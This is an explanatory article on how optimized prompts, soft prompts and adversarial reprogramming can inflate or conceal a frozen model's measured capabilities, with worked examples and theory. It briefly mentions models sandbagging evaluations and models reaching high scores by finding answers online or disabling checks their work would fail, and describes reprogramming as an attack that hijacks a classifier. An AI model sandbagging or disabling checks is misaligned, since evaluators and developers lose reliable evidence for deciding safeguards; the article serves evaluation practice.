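# Inputs optimized to make a model look competent, and what they mean for capability evaluation

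## What an optimized input is, and why it troubles evaluators

An optimized input is text, or a block of numbers standing in for text, found by searching for whatever raises a model's score on a test. Suppose a language model takes a test of 100 multiple-choice questions about plant diseases, with four options each, and gets 27 right, about what it would get by guessing. An engineer then writes a program that puts each of thousands of short passages in front of every question, scores the answers, and keeps the passage that does best. With that passage in place, the model gets 91 right, even though nobody has changed the model itself.

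Any of three things could have produced the 91. The model may have been able to identify plant diseases all along and only needed the right instruction, the passage may have contained the answers, or the passage may have pushed the output into a form that the scoring program happens to count as correct. An evaluator (anyone who tests models to report what they can do, whether at a company, a government institute or a university) has to work out which of these happened, and can't do that from the score alone.

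### The model, the prompt and the test

A language model's response to an input depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) reports 774 million weights for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. A frozen model's weights are kept fixed, so only its input can change its behavior.

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the rest of the model can calculate with. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, a 12-token sentence becomes a grid of 12 rows and 1,000 columns. The model then calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again,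 until it draws a special token that means stop.

Here, a prompt is the text that comes before a test question. It can include an instruction, such as "Reply with one letter", and few-shot examples, which are questions paired with their answers. These examples show the form of the task and sometimes much of its substance. The same prompt goes before every question on the test, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat as standard practice in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. This restriction is important because a prompt written separately for each question could simply state the answer.

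Yu and colleagues also give the search an exact form. A task is a set of N pairs, each a question x with its correct answer y. The loss of a candidate prompt P is

L(P) = −(1/N) × [log p(y₁ | P, x₁) + … + log p(y_N | P, x_N)]

where p(y | P, x) is the probability that the frozen model outputs y when its input is P followed by x. A low loss means that the correct answers have become likely. Ordinary training lowers a loss of this kind by changing the weights, while a prompt search leaves the weights alone and varies P. The correct answers appear in the formula, though. A search that minimizes this loss cannot run without them, and they shape whatever prompt comes out.

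Such a search can look for a hard prompt or a soft prompt. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens from the vocabulary, so anyone can read it, although a string found by a program may make little sense. A soft prompt consists of vectors the same length as the model's embeddings, and the search sets their numbers freely instead of taking them from the lookup table. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes a version in which these vectors come directly before the embeddings of the question. The search may start from the embeddings of a real sentence and adjust them.

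Any hard prompt can be turned into a soft one by looking up its tokens. The way back is mostly closed: as *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a vector that is not in the lookup table has no accurate translation into a token. That paper uses the fact to hide the wording of prompts. For an evaluator it means that nobody can inspect a soft prompt for answers by reading it. And there is plenty of room for answers. Li and Liang, who go further and set the model's internal values at the prompt's positions in every layer, needed about 250,000 adjustable numbers for one task. That is very little beside the weights and a great deal beside an answer key of 100 letters. (Nor is the trick confined to text: one fixed pattern added to every picture can give an image-recognition network a new task.)

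The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of items with a fixed way of scoring them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the method as a simple trick: researchers split the data in two, do whatever they like with the training part, and rank models on the test part. A prompt search needs the same split, with some items used to choose the prompt and others held out for scoring. The engineer with the plant-disease test instead searched and scored on the same 100 questions.

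*Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handbook, describes a researcher whose method gets 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps trying, and stops to report 77% after eight experiments. But a score on 100 items depends partly on luck. A method with a true accuracy of 65% will score between about 56% and 74% on most sets of that size, so anyone who tries many settings and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. An automatic prompt search may make thousands of tries, far more than the researcher's eight.

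The current official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ranks tuning on the reported items among the most common and serious mistakes evaluators make. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance proposes splitting the items three ways: two to five for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at this last set until the tuning is over. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can shrink with a very large benchmark.

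### Where a correct answer can come from

A correct answer can come from the model's weights, the optimized input, or the rule that reads or scores the output. Often more than one of these contributes.

A model's weights may store general knowledge from training, such as how rust differs from mildew on a leaf, or something narrower. If the training data happened to include the test questions, the weights contain an answer key, and a high score is weak evidence that the model knows about plants. This is one reason to keep test data away from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a program in July 2026 that does this, starting with models that handle images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

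An optimized input can contain much of what its author knew about the subject. Someone who understands plant pathology, for example, can write a good deal of it into a prompt. A search program that has no information about plant pathology can also add it to a prompt, because the program repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the correct answers and keeps the prompts whose outputs match.

The scoring rule is easier to overlook. It converts the model's output, which is probabilities and text, into the label the test requires. One common method uses a verbalizer, which *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) defines as a mapping from each label to a word. To classify film reviews, a scorer might use "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, and compare the model's probabilities for only those two words. The model may assign both words very low probability and generate something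 else if allowed to write freely. The scorer still records an answer, and a different pair of words might have produced the opposite one.

A cruder scoring rule, such as one that takes the first capital letter between A and D as the answer, will mark the reply "A difficult question" as option A. The number of attempts also affects the score. If a question counts as solved when any one of five attempts is right, pure guessing on four options solves about 76% of the questions. The International Network also warns of models that reach high scores through loopholes, for instance by finding the answers online or by disabling checks that their work would have failed. An artifact is a score that comes from the input, the search or the scoring rather than from the capability under test.

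An invented example shows how the input can do the work. Cut the plant-disease test down to five numbered questions whose correct answers are C, A, D, A and B, and suppose the winning prompt is this:

> Question 1: C. Question 2: A. Question 3: D. Question 4: A. Question 5: B.

The model now scores five out of five. Its weights contribute the ability to match a question's number and copy the letter beside it, but that has nothing to do with plants. With five new questions under the same numbers, the score drops to chance. Anyone who read this prompt would recognize the answer key, but the same key can be written to look a little like advice, such as "If the question mentions roses, choose C; if it mentions wheat, choose A". A soft prompt could have the same effect with no readable text to arouse suspicion.

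Now suppose that the prompt "Reply with one letter and nothing else", which contains no botany, also gives five out of five. If the model had been writing long replies that the scorer misread, the knowledge was already in the weights and the prompt only put the answers in a form the scorer could read. This is elicitation, which means drawing out a capability that the model has but does not show by default.

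A one-page guide to telling rust, mildew and blight apart could also bring the score to five out of five. It would probably help on held-out questions as well, because it applies to plants in general, so those questions expose the answer key but not the guide. Yet if the model could not tell the diseases apart before, the facts came from the page. This is teaching, which means using data, an input or training to supply a capability that the model lacked. Teaching has no sharp boundary here either, because using the guide takes an ability to apply written rules, which only some models have.

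### Two opposite errors

An evaluator can mistakenly credit the model with what the input supplied, or miss an ability because nobody tried a good input. The International Network's guidance mentions both problems, noting that a model may have capabilities it does not display under default settings, and that an elicitation process may overfit, matching the test items so closely that the result holds for nothing else.

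The second error, missing an ability, can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists several ways to improve a finished model's performance: writing better prompts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, or running it inside a program that has it refine its work step by step. The institute estimates that such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times as much computation in training. A model tested with a bare question may therefore look much weaker than it will when someone uses these methods. A low score can also be deliberate, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls sandbagging.

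The longer an evaluator searches for a good input, the less likely they are to miss an ability the model has, but the more likely they are to build the answers into the input.

This problem matters beyond league tables because developers now use scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, maps capability thresholds to protective measures. One threshold concerns systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. If evaluators miss that ability, the developer may release the model with weaker protection than it needs. The policy also allows for safety arguments based on inability, such as an assessment showing that a model could not carry out irreversible sabotage. Such an argument is weak if evaluators did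 not search thoroughly for inputs that would have revealed the ability.

Official bodies mostly worry that evaluations will underestimate what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do. That seems the right standard for misuse, since an attacker will try more than the default prompt. Most evaluations of AI risk tend to underestimate the worst cases, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

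Overestimating a model can also do harm. A developer may hold back a harmless model, or spend effort guarding against a danger that only the test prompt created. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that evaluation results also inform decisions about which systems to buy and how to use them, so buyers can be harmed too. A farm service that chose the plant-disease model for its score of 91 could end up with a model that guesses as soon as the questions change. Overestimation can also be a safety problem. If a company has a model check software for security holes because the model passed a test with a prompt fitted to that test, it will miss some of them.

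A recent release shows how much such results can matter. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after pausing it for triggering safety protocols. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Because the flaws were unknown, a hidden answer key is an implausible explanation. The experts could still have hinted at where to look, so an evaluator would want to see what they typed before judging how much of the result to credit to the model.

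## Adversarial reprogramming: one fixed input that gives a network a new task

Adversarial reprogramming makes a frozen network perform a new task by adding one fixed, learned pattern to every input. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the method in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They took six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "goldfish" and "ostrich", and got them to count squares and read handwritten digits.

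The researchers presented this as an attack. Someone could, for example, use a photo service's classifier to solve CAPTCHAs while the service pays for the computing. For an evaluator, the method is a simple example of a network passing a test it wasn't trained for. The researchers also tried it on networks with random weights, which gives some idea of how much passing depends on training.

### How the program works

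Call the network's original function f. It takes a large picture and returns one of 1,000 labels. The new task takes a small image x and asks for a different label, g(x). The attacker needs two conversions: h_f turns the small image into a large picture that the network accepts, and h_g turns the network's label into an answer to the new task. The attack works if

h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

for nearly every x.

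The first conversion puts the small image in the middle of a large picture and fills the space around it with a learned frame, which the researchers call the adversarial program:

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

Here W is a grid of adjustable numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel. M is a mask with 0 where the small image goes and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying the two grids entry by entry, written ⊙, leaves the middle of the program blank. The function tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1, the same range as the pixel values in the networks' usual pictures. For a picture 299 pixels wide with a 28-pixel digit in the middle, the frame has about 266,000 adjustable numbers.

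The second conversion is a fixed table. The researchers assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten labels of the new task, with no regard for what the labels mean. The search then adjusts W to make this quantity small, averaged over labeled examples:

−log p(assigned ImageNet label | small image + P) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the same kind of loss as in a prompt search, and the second penalizes large values in W to reduce overfitting. At each step, the search calculates how a small change to each number in the frame would change the loss, then adjusts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation requires access to the network's weights.

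In one task, the network had to count squares. Each small image was 36 pixels wide and contained between one and ten white squares, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. An arbitrary table matched labels to counts, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The researchers fitted one frame for each network and tested it on 100,000 sampled images. Accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99% across networks. Because the frame is the same for every image, the network's own calculations must carry the number of squares from the middle of the picture to the output.

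### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

It is odd that a fixed frame can do this at all, and with the simplest kind of model it can't. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Split its input into an image x and a program θ, with weights v_x and v_θ. The output is then

v_x · x + v_θ · θ

The second term is the same for every image. Suppose a pixel has the value 2 and the weight 3, and the program contributes 5. The output is 11. If the program contributes −5 instead, the output is 1. In both cases, raising the pixel by one adds 3 to the output. The program can push the model toward one answer for all images, which amounts to changing a constant (a bias), but it can't change how the model processes an image.

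Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming needs a nonlinear interaction between image and program. Most neural networks have one. A common building block, the ReLU unit, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the image contributes 3 and the program nothing, the unit outputs 3. If the program contributes −10, it switches the unit off for any image that contributes less than 10, because the sum is negative. By switching off some units and leaving others on, a fixed program can select which of the network's calculations reach the output.

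### Trained and untrained networks

The researchers then moved to harder tasks. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories. They also scrambled the pixels of the digits, so that nothing in them looked like an ordinary image. Finally, they repeated the ordinary digit task on the same six designs with random weights. These are the accuracies on test images, in percent:

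| Network | Digits | Scrambled digits | CIFAR-10 | Digits, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 93.3 |

The networks scored nearly the same on training and test digits, so the frames had not simply memorized the training set. The networks also did about as well on scrambled digits, which have no edges or curves. This suggests that their success did not depend on digits sharing those features with photographs.

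The last column is harder to interpret. Five of the six random networks scored between 10% and 45%, where guessing gives about 10%, and Elsayed and colleagues took this as a sign that the original training matters. But the sixth reached 93%. They were surprised that most of the random networks did so badly, and suggested that the cause might be something as simple as badly scaled weights. They couldn't tell whether no good frames existed for these networks or the search had failed to find them.

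Later work mostly repeated the negative finding. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the method works across several text tasks but is less effective on untrained networks. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, treated failure on untrained networks as an established result and looked for a general explanation. For each digit, there is a direction in which the frame should change to make that digit's correct label more likely. If these directions agree across digits, one frame can serve them all, and if they disagree, they cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement by

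r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖gᵢ‖₁

where gᵢ is the direction for digit i (its gradient), g is the average of these directions, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. In their approximation, the possible improvement equals ‖g‖₁, so it also grows with the number of pixels in the frame. This fits the linear argument: in a linear model with two classes, examples from opposite classes pull the program in exactly opposite directions.

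In their most surprising case, they could not reprogram a small network trained on handwritten Chinese digits to read MNIST digits, although they could do this with a network trained on photographs of animals and objects. Training on a similar task evidently did not make the network easier to reprogram.

### Random networks can be reprogrammed after all

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, disputed both the explanation and the finding about random networks. They pointed out that in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, agreement measured before reprogramming did not correlate significantly with the accuracy reached, and that a measure available only after reprogramming can't predict much. They also proved that certain random networks can be reprogrammed.

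The proof concerns a network with one layer of k ReLU units:

N(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁ · x) + … + a_k · max(0, w_k · x)

All the weights are random, and each aⱼ is positive or negative with equal probability. A positive output means class A and a negative one means class B. The task is a simplified version of classifying black-and-white digits. Class A's template φ is a pattern of d black or white pixels, and class B's template is its negative. Each pixel of an example matches its class template with probability ½ + τ, so a small τ makes the task hard.

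A unit that responds to patterns resembling the class A template is helpful if its output weight aⱼ is positive, because it then pushes the network's output toward A when the input is an A. If aⱼ is negative, it pushes the output toward B instead. In a random network, about half the units are helpful and half are unhelpful, so their effects tend to cancel. Englert and Lazić choose a program p that adds nothing to the helpful units and a large negative amount to the unhelpful ones. This mostly silences the unhelpful units, so the remaining ones push the output toward the correct class.

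Finding such a program means solving k equations (one per unit) in d unknowns (one per pixel), so the proof requires the network to be no wider than its input (k ≤ d). It also requires that d be large, that the examples not be too large in scale, and that the task not be too hard (1/τ must grow more slowly than √k). Under these conditions, the expected accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100%. However, the construction uses the template φ, so whoever writes the program already knows what separates the two classes and uses that knowledge to choose which random units to keep.

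They also proved that training can make reprogramming fail. Suppose the original training data are such that examples of the same class always overlap positively and examples of opposite classes never do, and that training continues indefinitely in tiny steps. All the units that stay active then end up pointing in one of two directions, one for each original class. With only two kinds of unit left, the program can do little more than tip the balance between them, much as in the linear model. For any new task that runs against the chosen label table, and for any program whatever, the accuracy is at most

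½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos² α)

where α is the angle between the new task's template and the difference of the two directions. As dτ² grows, this approaches ½, which is guessing. The result doesn't cover someone who may swap the two labels after seeing the task, and Englert and Lazić left it to later experiments to check whether long training has this effect in practice.

Their own experiments used realistic random networks and the MNIST digits. They suspected the batch-normalization layers, which shift and rescale the signals inside a network using a mean and a variance recorded during training. An untrained network has no recorded values, so its software uses a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the layers do nothing. Without changing any weights or using any digits, Englert and Lazić passed a single batch of 50 images of pure noise through each random network, let these layers record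 the mean and variance of their signals, and then froze everything.

They then fitted programs on the 60,000 training digits, blending each digit into the program instead of putting a frame around it. With the digit making up about 4.6% of the blend, the six networks' average accuracy on the test digits ranged from 72.0% to 91.8%, and five of them exceeded 88%. On two harder datasets with the same format, the averages were 70–77% for pictures of clothing and 43–76% for handwritten Japanese characters.

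Some of the improvement came from the blending. With the original frame layout, the best averages for the four designs that both teams tested were 81% for Inception V3, 79% for ResNet V2 101, 38% for ResNet V2 152 and 77% for ResNet V2 50. The first three are well above Elsayed and colleagues' results, but the last is below their 93%. The two teams also used different software and search settings. The results also depended on chance, since some searches found a good program while others, on the same design with new random weights, found nothing useful.

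Still, the low scores of 2018 had seemed to show that a network must learn something from its original task before anyone can reprogram it, and these results show that this is false for digits. Much of the earlier failure came from the way the random networks had been set up. An evaluator who uses a badly set up untrained model for comparison can therefore overestimate the importance of training. Trained networks did score higher on digits, and one random design lagged far behind the others, so the results don't show that training is useless.

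### What the network contributes

A network with random weights has learned nothing about digits. If it can still classify 90% of test digits correctly, that is because the search encoded information from the 60,000 labeled examples in the program.

The program has plenty of room for a digit classifier, and MNIST is an easy test. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units reaches 96.7% accuracy after training on the same 60,000 digits, which is about as good as the reprogrammed ImageNet networks. The small network has about 26,500 weights, a tenth of the numbers in the 2018 frame. *HalfNet* (2026) reports good accuracy on MNIST from a single layer of random units when training adjusts only the output weights. In *A comparative analysis of a neural network with calculated weights* (2025), a network whose weights were calculated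 from just 30 sample digits, without training, got 63% of the test set right. Elsayed and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 scores are also close to what ordinary fully connected networks achieve.

So a score of 97% on digits is very weak evidence of what the ImageNet network could do beforehand. The program mostly teaches the network the task, and like the one-page guide to plant diseases, it also works on held-out items. A more direct check would be to fit the same kind of program without the network.

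The network does contribute a large supply of ready-made nonlinear calculations. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these calculations alone can achieve. Williams and colleagues froze random weights and trained only the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. (Elsayed and colleagues describe their frame as equivalent to a bias in the network's first layer.) They proved that a wide enough layer of such units can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. The idea resembles the vote-silencing proof. Among enough random units, some will by chance nearly match the units of any desired network, and the biases can switch off the rest.

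The proof requires enormous widths, but much narrower networks worked in the experiments. A network with 32,000 hidden units and one fixed set of random weights learned seven image tasks, including MNIST, by fitting a new set of biases for each. On most of the tasks, its accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size. The proof doesn't carry over directly to reprogramming, because a bias for every unit gives more control than a frame around a picture, but it makes the success of random networks much less mysterious.

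### Other kinds of data

The same construction also works on inputs other than images. *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021) used image classifiers to sort texts and DNA sequences. It notes that counting words is often enough to tell a text's topic or whether a review is favorable, so success on those tasks may need little from the network. Simple counts do not give competitive results on DNA, where the order of the letters matters. Other researchers have reprogrammed speech models to classify time series, and language models trained on English to work with protein sequences. The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (2025) treats reprogramming, soft prompts and ordinary written prompts as versions of one method, because each changes the input of a frozen model and then interprets its output. That seems right as a description of the mechanics, and prompts can steer even transformers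 (the design behind most language models) with random weights.

Interpreting the output has become a larger part of the method. The 2018 table matched labels arbitrarily. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes three later kinds of table. One matches each new label to the original label the network gives most often to images with that new label, another is updated as the search goes on, and a Bayesian version estimates how strongly each original label indicates each new one. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) builds its mapping from the network's complete response instead of its top predictions. These methods use the training labels again to fit the mapping, so a better score may come from a better reading of the outputs, with no change in what the network does with the image.

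### When reprogramming succeeds

Researchers have recently proposed two theories to predict when reprogramming will succeed. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, start from an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between examples. If the kernel treats two differently labeled examples as nearly identical, the network will struggle to separate them. The smallest eigenvalue of the table of similarities reflects how well the kernel distinguishes examples, and the larger it is, the lower the guaranteed upper limit on training error. Under further assumptions, a larger smallest eigenvalue for the original network implies a larger one for the reprogrammed network, which would explain why better source networks tend to be easier to reprogram.

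The evidence for this is mixed. Chung and colleagues report that the predicted pattern appeared in two of the three network families they tested, and say that one of their assumptions can't be checked in practice. In their CIFAR-10 runs with a trainable frame, accuracy was only about 7–16%, close to guessing, so an evaluator can't learn much from those runs about adversarial programs that work.

The more useful account is by Ye, Chen and Liu (2026), in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, who analyze the input program and the label table instead of the network between them. They prove that reprogramming can fall short in two ways even with unlimited data. The network may give the same label to examples that the new task needs to separate, in which case no relabeling can recover the difference. Or the labels may keep the difference, but the permitted tables can't express the right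 relabeling. With limited data there is also an estimation error. For programs added to the input of a standard ReLU network, the number of examples that guarantees a result within ε of the best possible error grows roughly as

(c · p + h) / ε²

where p is the number of adjustable values in the program, h measures the flexibility of the label table, and c depends on the network's design. A larger program can do more, but it needs more data to fit reliably.

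Their experiment with digits is nearly the opposite of the 2018 one. They took networks already trained to recognize upright digits and asked whether digits turned by 90 degrees were odd or even. The program could only rotate the image by one of four angles, and the label table could label each of the ten digits odd or even, which allows 1,024 different tables. That makes 4 × 1,024, or 4,096, settings, far too few to store what digits look like.

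With 50 labeled examples, the search found settings with an error below 1% on held-out digits for both networks tested. Without the rotation, or with a label table that could only split the digits at a single point (low digits one way, high digits the other), the error was between 33% and 40% even after 3,200 examples. With random weights instead of trained ones, the error was 44% for one network and 51% for the other, compared with about 50% for guessing.

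This is compatible with the strong results Englert and Lazić got from random networks, because their program could supply more. It had at least 150,000 adjustable numbers, fitted to 60,000 labeled digits, so it could provide the knowledge that the random networks lacked. A program with only 4,096 settings could supply much less, so the ability to tell digits apart had to be in the network already.

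## How prompts steer transformers with random weights

A transformer with random weights can also perform useful tasks when given the right input. For a very small transformer, that input is the solution to a few equations, and each part has a known purpose. With the random image networks, it was hard to see how a learned frame encoded the information from 60,000 digits.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) gives equations for calculating a soft prompt that makes a single-layer transformer with random weights approximate any reasonably smooth function. The method requires neither training the network nor searching for the prompt.

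### Attention as a weighted average

A transformer combines information from different positions in its input through a calculation called attention. To produce an output at the last position, which here holds the question (the query), the layer calculates a score and a value for every position. The score depends on both the query and the vector at that position, while the value depends only on the vector. The output is an average of the values:

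output = (e^s₁ · v₁ + … + e^s_m · v_m) / (e^s₁ + … + e^s_m)

where s₁ to s_m are the scores and v₁ to v_m the values. Suppose there are two positions with scores 0 and 1.1 and values 2 and 10. Since e⁰ is 1 and e^1.1 is about 3, the second value counts three times as much as the first, and the output is about 8. In a full model each value is a list of numbers, but Hsu and Lai read out only one number, so a single value per position is enough here.

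A soft prompt adds positions to this average. Whoever chooses the prompt's vectors therefore chooses which values go into the average and how much each counts for a given query.

### Kernel regression

Statisticians have used an average of this form since 1964 to estimate an unknown function from samples. Given n samples, each a point xᵢ with a measured answer yᵢ, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the answer at a new point x as

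estimate(x) = (K₁ · y₁ + … + K_n · y_n) / (K₁ + … + K_n), with Kᵢ = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²)

Samples close to x count most. The bandwidth h determines how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance.

Take the samples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which lie on the curve y = x², and a bandwidth of 0.5. For the query x = 1, the middle sample has K = 1 and the two others have K = e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The estimate is

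(0.135 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0.135 × 4) / (0.135 + 1 + 0.135) ≈ 1.21

The true answer is 1. The estimate is too high because the sample at 2 raises it more than the sample at 0 lowers it. At x = 1.5, where there is no sample, the estimate is 2.48 and the true answer is 2.25. But at x = 5, the estimate is 4 and the true answer is 25. An average of stored answers can never be larger than the largest of them, so the method can estimate values between samples but can't extend the curve beyond them.

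### Solving for the prompt

To make attention calculate this estimate, Hsu and Lai multiply out the exponent:

−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h² = −x² / 2h² + (xᵢ / h²) · x − xᵢ² / 2h²

The first term is the same for every sample, so it cancels when the estimator divides by the sum. The remaining terms form a straight line in x. For the three samples above, the lines are 0, 4x − 2 and 8x − 8. At x = 1 they give scores of 0, 2 and 0, and the attention formula gives (0 + 7.39 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 9.39, which is again 1.21.

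The scores in this small transformer are straight lines in x too. The network's random weights determine three fixed vectors a, b and c, such that a prompt vector p gets the score (a · p)x + b · p and the value c · p. For each sample, it is then enough to find a p that satisfies

a · p = xᵢ / h²
b · p = −xᵢ² / 2h²
c · p = yᵢ

These are three equations, and p has as many unknowns as the network is wide (256 in most of Hsu and Lai's experiments). The equations have a solution unless the random vectors line up in a special way, which has probability zero. When there are many solutions, Hsu and Lai take the shortest one. If x has several coordinates instead of one, each extra coordinate adds an equation. A new draw of random weights changes a, b, c and the solved vectors, but the output stays practically the same.

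But the query's own position also enters the average, with a score and a value that the prompt can't change. If this position had a score of 0 and a value of 10 in the example, the output would be 2.06 instead of 1.21. Hsu and Lai make the extra term negligible by adding a constant β to the right-hand side of the second equation. This raises all the prompt's scores by β, which multiplies their influence relative to the query's position by e^β. With β = 8, that influence is almost 3,000 times as large, and the output is back to 1.21.

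The prompt stores the sampled answers, and attention interpolates between them. Anyone with the network's weights can read the samples from the prompt, since multiplying a prompt vector by c gives yᵢ and multiplying it by a gives xᵢ / h². The transformer contributes the exponentials and the averaging, which are part of its design and need no training.

With a prompt full of samples, a transformer with random weights also gives good answers to new questions that resemble those in the prompt, even though it had learned nothing beforehand.

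### What a longer prompt buys

The construction uses one prompt vector per sample, so the prompt length n is also the number of samples. Hsu and Lai's error guarantee depends on two properties of the task. One is smoothness, a number α between 0 and 1 such that the answers at two points differ by at most a constant times (distance)^α. The other is d, the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary. On the surface of a sphere d is 2, although each point has three coordinates. If the samples and the queries come at random from the same region, the average squared error shrinks at least as fast as

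n^(−2α / (2α + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. With α = 1 and d = 2 this is 1/√n, so a prompt 100 times as long cuts the squared error about tenfold. With d = 10, it takes about 64 times as many vectors just to halve the error. No other method could guarantee a faster rate from noisy samples of such functions, logarithmic factors aside, which means that the random network loses nothing here compared with the best statistical methods.

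The price is that the prompt vectors have to get larger. More samples call for a narrower bandwidth, which makes the lines steeper and the scores bigger. The length of each vector grows at most in proportion to

n^(2 / (2α + d))

which is √n for the sphere. A wider network makes this cheaper, because it spreads the same equations over more unknowns. If the attention weights are random and the network has width w, the bound falls to about n^(2/(2α + d)) / √w plus a constant. When the layers that convert numbers into vectors and back are random as well, it becomes n^(2/(2α + d)) / w + √w, and in the experiments the vectors did first get shorter and then longer as the network got wider.

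### Existing, being found, and working on new queries

Saying that "a prompt can make a random transformer do this task" can mean that a suitable prompt exists, that an optimizer can find one, or that the prompt works on queries not used to choose it. These three claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence.

Hsu and Lai's theorem shows that a prompt exists for almost every random network of the kind they study. It also covers new queries, because the guaranteed error is an average over random points from the region. It doesn't show that an optimizer would find such a prompt, since they calculate the prompt directly.

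Hsu and Lai took noisy samples of a smooth function on a sphere and tested each prompt on 1,000 new points. The solved prompts did practically as well as kernel regression, both on a network with random attention weights and on a fully random one. They then used a standard optimizer to adjust the prompts. On the network with only random attention weights, the optimized prompts improved slightly faster than the solved ones as the prompts got longer. On the fully random network, the optimizer learned nothing useful, even though the solved prompt showed that a good one existed. They attribute this failure to the scale of the random weights, which made the attention scores too large for the optimizer. An evaluator whose search fails therefore can't conclude that no input would have worked.

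In another comparison, they trained the weights and used either no prompt or a fixed random prompt. Without a prompt, the squared error stayed at about 1 regardless of the number of samples, because with a single position there is nothing to average over. With the random prompt, the network with fixed input and output layers did very well. The prompt contained no information about the function, so the extra positions helped only as working space.

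All this applies to a single attention layer without the other parts of a real transformer. Those parts usually let a network represent more functions, but Hsu and Lai say it isn't obvious that this also holds for prompting with random weights.

#### Networks built to be prompted

Similar-sounding earlier theorems about the power of soft prompts depend on specially built weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any desired accuracy, there is a single transformer that prompts can steer to approximate any function whose output doesn't change too quickly with its input. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. With three possible inputs and two possible outputs, for example, there would be 2³ = 8 functions. The proof builds a transformer that contains all eight and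 uses the prompt as an index from 1 to 8 to select one.

That network's weights already contain every possible set of answers, and the prompt only selects one. Hsu and Lai's network has no stored answers, so the prompt must include them.

Later results need much smaller networks. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention calculation can approximate any continuous function if the prompt can set the network's internal values, as in Li and Liang's method. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved universality for transformers with just one attention layer, and *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a transformer that prompts can program to imitate other neural networks. As Hsu and Lai point out, these results rely on particular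 weights that training isn't guaranteed to produce. They prove only that suitable networks can be constructed, so an evaluator can't apply them to an arbitrary model under test.

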